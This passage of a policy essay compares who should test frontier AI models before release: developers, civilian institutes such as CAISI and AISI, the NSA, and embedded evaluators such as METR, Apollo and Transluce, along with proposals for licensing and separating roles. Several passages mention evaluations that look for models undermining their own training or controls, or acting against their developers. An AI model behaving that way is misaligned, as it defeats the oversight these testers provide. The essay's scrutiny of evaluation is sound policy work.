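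A workable compromise would be to keep the tasks secret but publish the procedure, the burden of proof, and a definition of the ability that counts as dangerous, about as specific as OpenAI's definitions. NIST's AITE programme already keeps test data hidden and publishes results.

An agency could then update the tests as they become outdated, which a legislature would do too slowly. But the power to block a model needs a firmer basis than an agency's own decision. Despite its objections in June, Anthropic wants the government to have that power under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led framework, which she argues would let people see and question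 it. Any of these proposals would at least have given a company in Anthropic's position a written standard to dispute.

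## Who should run the tests?

The developer, a civilian institute such as AISI, a security agency such as the NSA and an independent organisation such as METR may all test the same model before its release. None of the four has everything a good tester needs:

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, from the first day of training | Knows the model best | Profits from a good result | Decides what to keep private | Reports that it writes itself, with some legal duties |
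| Civilian institute | Whatever the developer grants | High, though CAISI has few staff | No stake in the company, but its government can lean on it | Withholds dangerous details | Can publish, if its government lets it |
| Security agency | Voluntary on paper | Highest in codebreaking and real attacks | No stake in sales, but wants the models for its own work | Almost total | Mostly behind closed doors |
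| Third-party evaluator | Whatever the developer grants, now sometimes a great deal | High, with few staff | Needs the developer's goodwill | Accepts redactions | Publishes what its agreement allows |

### The developer

The company that trains a model can test it earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else. Its engineers have every version of the model and all the logs, while outsiders have usually seen only the final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model inside the company. An outsider who can only send the model questions cannot check these procedures.

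A company that tests its own model earns money from a good result. It can get one without falsifying anything, because it chooses the tests, decides when to stop and writes the summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's August risk report, which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The public version said that research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private version's figures that one indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative summary than "less than two".

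The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic's private doubts ran in both directions. But the sentence expressed more certainty than the company had, and readers know this only because an outsider saw both versions. Outsiders can also review in public, as METR (2026) did when it published two successive reviews of a section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR listed the differences between the reviews and expected the company to revise the public report along the same lines.

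Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a shared tester, funded by the frontier companies, that would test models they volunteered up to 30 days before release. He based the proposal on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. Taylor (2026), who helped to set up the American institute at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". The objection is weaker if the tester would also be supervised as FINRA is, by a federal agency that approves its rules. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without such an agency above it, an industry tester would have the same conflict of interest as its members.

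### What a civilian institute offers

In 2024 AISI argued for testers outside the companies. An independent tester has no stake in the result and can decide for itself which risks to look for, so its findings can confirm or contradict a company's claims. It may also notice weaknesses the developer missed, and its results give a government early warning of abilities the rest of the state must prepare for. AISI didn't offer to certify models as safe, because it considered the science too young.

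AISI's record since then supports much of this. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The developers wrote those documents, so the count could miss work that CAISI did in secret. But by Transformer's count, CAISI had about $15 million this year, including half of a $10 million loan, while AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

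The strongest objection to a civilian institute is that it has no power of its own. CAISI depends on developers for access and can't make anyone in the federal government or the companies act on its findings. When the government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, CAISI had apparently tested the model days before, and its director had reportedly briefed officials on what the model could do. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's tests had little influence on it.

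Defenders of the institutes can reply that it is much easier to give a weak tester legal powers than to remove a conflict of interest. That argument depends on the government wanting independent results, and events at CAISI in 2026 have put that in doubt.

### The troubles at CAISI

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head of CAISI since then.

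On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the reason was that CAISI should pause while the government carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, describes an intensified debate in Washington over who should do the testing.

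A short pause in publishing makes some sense, because the order created a classified test of hacking ability and a detailed public report on the same ability might reveal what that test measures. That reason doesn't apply to a model's cost, its math scores or its resistance to common jailbreaks, all of which CAISI had published before.

The halt also had exceptions. In July CAISI published its results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and (with AISI) Kimi K3. Perhaps the order applied only to American models, or perhaps officials allowed findings that put American models ahead. Either way, the public would keep getting CAISI's reports on foreign models but not on the ones most Americans use.

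Republican senator Ted Budd had asked for the reports to continue. In a letter of 26 June to two White House officials, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers. He also praised CAISI for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models and so helping American businesses avoid them. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two agencies to work together, with CAISI publishing its research "to the extent possible". His letter shows that open testing has support beyond the administration's opponents, though he defended publication partly as a way to beat China.

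By autumn, the dispute had shifted to who directs CAISI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had written to both men. A senior Commerce Department official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited them six months earlier to help run CAISI, so the department may have wanted the change as well.

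Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 8 November 2026). The article also said that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a regular budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared that the White House would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or that findings would be softened to please the industry.

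The government has given two answers, neither of which explains why CAISI's reports stopped or who could now stop a report. Speaking to The Information, an official at the White House cited trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department as the reason to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people making AI policy. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI, the White House did not address its specific questions, but sent a statement that mentioned Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

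The first answer has some merit, because a tester whom the president's staff know and consult may have more effect than CAISI had in June, when its tests made little difference. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought the move could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI is evidence that being close to a country's leader can work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, yet AISI publishes results for named American models, including findings that reflect badly on its own tests.

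Testers' closeness to power is therefore a smaller problem than the lack of protection for their findings. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a CAISI result. But a director who can lose the job in four days has good reason to be careful, and readers can't judge reports they never see. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had already argued in June that the administration was hard to trust to oversee AI risks because it had cut agencies and was open to outside interests.

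The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make it harder for a president to dissolve the centre, but wouldn't by itself stop one from replacing its director or withholding a report. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. One option is the Department of Energy, which already has national security laboratories and supercomputers. Another is the Department of Defense, but that would put CAISI in the same department as the NSA and remove much of the reason for having two testers.

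### The NSA as tester

In May 2026 the administration was divided over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should evaluate models. Commerce officials resisted a White House plan to put a testing centre inside the intelligence community, according to a Washington Post report cited in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The order of 2 June then gave the NSA director authority to decide which models count as covered.

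The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. "Access" could mean testing an unreleased model, running a copy on government computers or simply using a company's service. Kosiba didn't name the companies involved or say whether any had shared a model before release.

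The argument for having the NSA run the tests is that it knows how real attacks work. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to keep the most capable hacking tools from the agency. AISI's cyber ranges have had no active defenders, so it is hard to tell from a model's success there how dangerous it would be to a real network. The NSA breaks into defended foreign networks and protects American military ones, so it is better placed to judge how much a model would add to a real attack.

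*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China would steal the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

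A civilian tester would have struggled with this, because judging the danger takes expert codebreakers and a detailed public report might have helped others find the weakness. An agency that breaks foreign codes has a motive to keep such a weakness secret, but here the NSA published a warning sooner than the companies expected and told organisations how to upgrade.

VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to probe the best models. This is plausible for staff, since tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, but more doubtful for skill. CAISI, a civilian body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and Transformer ranks its technical staff among the best in Washington. AISI, also civilian, built some of the most demanding hacking tests in use. The NSA's knowledge of hacking is also little evidence that it could run a laboratory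 trial with novices or judge a plan for making a virus.

The strongest objection is that the NSA's director helps set the classified standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch a mistake. If the NSA's testers allowed a model too few tokens to show a dangerous capability, the officials reviewing the result would answer to the director who had approved the method. A company could contest a wrong decision only with those same officials.

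Secrecy makes the objection stronger. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". This is one journalist's account, and it names neither the models nor the sources. If it is accurate, the United States has something close to the compulsory review that the June order expressly does not authorise, and the government does not publish its reasons for refusing a model.

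The NSA is also a customer. According to Defense One, The New York Times reported that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A separate directive in June required agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. An agency that wants to use a hacking tool may have reason to favour a long review, because it has the tool during that time and most defenders don't. It may also be more lenient when reviewing a model from a supplier it needs.

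Supporters can answer that somebody has to make the final decision, and that only an agency with security clearance can see all the evidence. That justifies giving the NSA a large part in testing for hacking and codebreaking, but not putting it in charge of all testing, which few people in Congress seem to want. Himes, a Democrat, and Budd, a Republican, both think the Commerce Department should have a role too.

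### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators used to get a few days or weeks of access to a nearly finished model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside teams would have lasting, "employee-like" access, check that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

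Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team this access. The team has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

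A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Their agreements are narrower:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Employee-like" access for a broad review of risks | Agreed topics for each assessor |
| People and time | Six people, with access meant to be ongoing | Six people for four months (Apollo); six weeks (Transluce) |
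| Payment | None for METR's autumn study, but free tokens | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can ask for delays |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the assessor Transluce, gives the most exact account of OpenAI's terms. It states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. From early December, Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can use a handful of models and see the models' raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's alignment tests and a large number of old transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

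An especially important restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. Such a model can do damage before the public knows it exists, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI partly addresses this by having Transluce give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on a bad result, but the public has to trust it to do so.

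Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, during which a team will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. Apollo, too, secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. These rights matter because readers who don't know that a company withheld something may take silence as good news instead of discounting the conclusion.

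Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its first long study from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

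Redaction was less of a problem earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could state that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The earlier study asked whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, while the later one used figures on research and computing that would be valuable to competitors, so the contrast doesn't prove that Anthropic became more secretive. Redaction probably does the most harm when the best evidence is also a trade secret.

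Delaying the publication of test findings is easier to justify than redacting them. If an assessor finds a way around a safeguard, the company needs time to fix it before the details become public. But companies replace their models every few months, so after a long delay a warning may come out when the model it concerns has already been replaced.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention that promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the four assessors credible and their projects valuable, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

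The four projects also mostly examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring rather than dangerous capabilities. In a capability evaluation, the main advantage of working inside the company would be the chance to check how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's capabilities. An embedded team could look at abandoned prompts, see whether anyone had fine-tuned the model for the test and run the best scaffold with a larger token budget. Neither company has announced a general right for assessors to do all of this. At Anthropic, SecureBio's involvement might lead to such checks in biology.

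In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on third parties such as METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has too few people for the job, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The comparison with banking therefore leaves out what makes supervision work, which is that a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

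METR partly answered doubts about its independence when it told readers that its host had removed most of the best evidence, since an evaluator under its host's control would be unlikely to do that. Social ties are also hard to avoid in a small field, because the people who can test a frontier model tend to know those who build one. Anthropic asks its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI's terms cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But an evaluator that can lose its access next month still has a reason to avoid some disputes with the developer, however honest its staff are.

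Small staffs also limit what outside testers can do. METR's autumn study took about 28 person-weeks of work, and Apollo's stay at OpenAI could take about 100 if all six people work full-time. A developer can put far more people on a single release. Small outside teams can check a sample of the company's work and ask difficult questions about it, but they can't repeat all of it.

### Proposals to separate the roles

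Most reformers want to keep several kinds of tester and divide the work among them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding federally funded research and development centres as assessors between the companies and the NSA. These centres are non-profit or university-run organisations that do long-term work for a government sponsor. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

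Under the proposal, a centre would assess the evaluation standards and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. The centres also have secure buildings and experience with both AI and classified material, which few non-profits have.

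An extra assessor takes time and money. The Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. It may be too optimistic about time, since the government gets a model for at most 30 days and a thorough evaluation can take several weeks. Sharing test results as they come in, instead of starting a second review after the first, would save time.

A deeper weakness is that the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A laboratory could safely tell the department about an honest error, such as a token budget that was too small. It might find it harder to resist political pressure if the department wanted a bad result for a company it was in a legal dispute with, as it has been with Anthropic this year. A centre with a different sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, would be better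 protected.

Accreditation would widen the choice of testers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill, the Great American AI Act, that would let CAISI license independent organisations to audit models. Frontier companies would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and authorise $100 million for it. The representatives hadn't introduced it by mid-2026, partly because most Democrats rejected its limits on state laws. California has gone ahead with its own system for certifying evaluators.

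Licensing a tester demands less than certifying a model, though critics can cite AISI's own caution and argue that a science too young to certify models may also be too young to show who is good at testing them. A licensing body can check that an evaluator keeps full records, separates tuning from final tests, discloses its ties and gets the same result when it repeats a test, all without declaring a model safe. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's arrangement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard could supply some of the rules on independence, and Transluce will document its working conditions against it.

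One precedent is the programme NIST has run since 1995 to validate encryption products in the US. Accredited private laboratories do the testing and the government issues the certificates, which keeps testing separate from setting the standard and making the final decision. The arrangement suits encryption because a product either follows the specification or doesn't, and the specification lasts for years. Tests of dangerous AI abilities, however, can become too easy within months. Manufacturers also pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. An AI version could avoid this by charging developers a fee and letting a public body choose the evaluator.

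Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of tests alongside the classified ones, built by engineers who work with the companies' own teams. He regrets that the American institute lacked the money and access to do this in 2023. He compares testing AI to making chips, where a test at the end of the line shows only that a wafer has failed, while measurements at each step show where it went wrong. Some fear that published tests would show adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public, and that people trust them for that reason.

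The comparison with ciphers only partly holds, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, while a test loses its value once a model has trained on the answers. CAISI could publish its methods and scores but keep the questions private, which would meet most of Taylor's aims. He would start with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material, where NIST already works with outside groups.

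Federal agencies could also require evidence from these tests before they buy an AI system. Taylor considers this the fastest option available, and a few pilot contracts would be enough to start. The requirement would give developers a commercial reason to give a public tester access, but only to models they want to sell. It would not cover a company's strongest model if the company kept that model for its own researchers.
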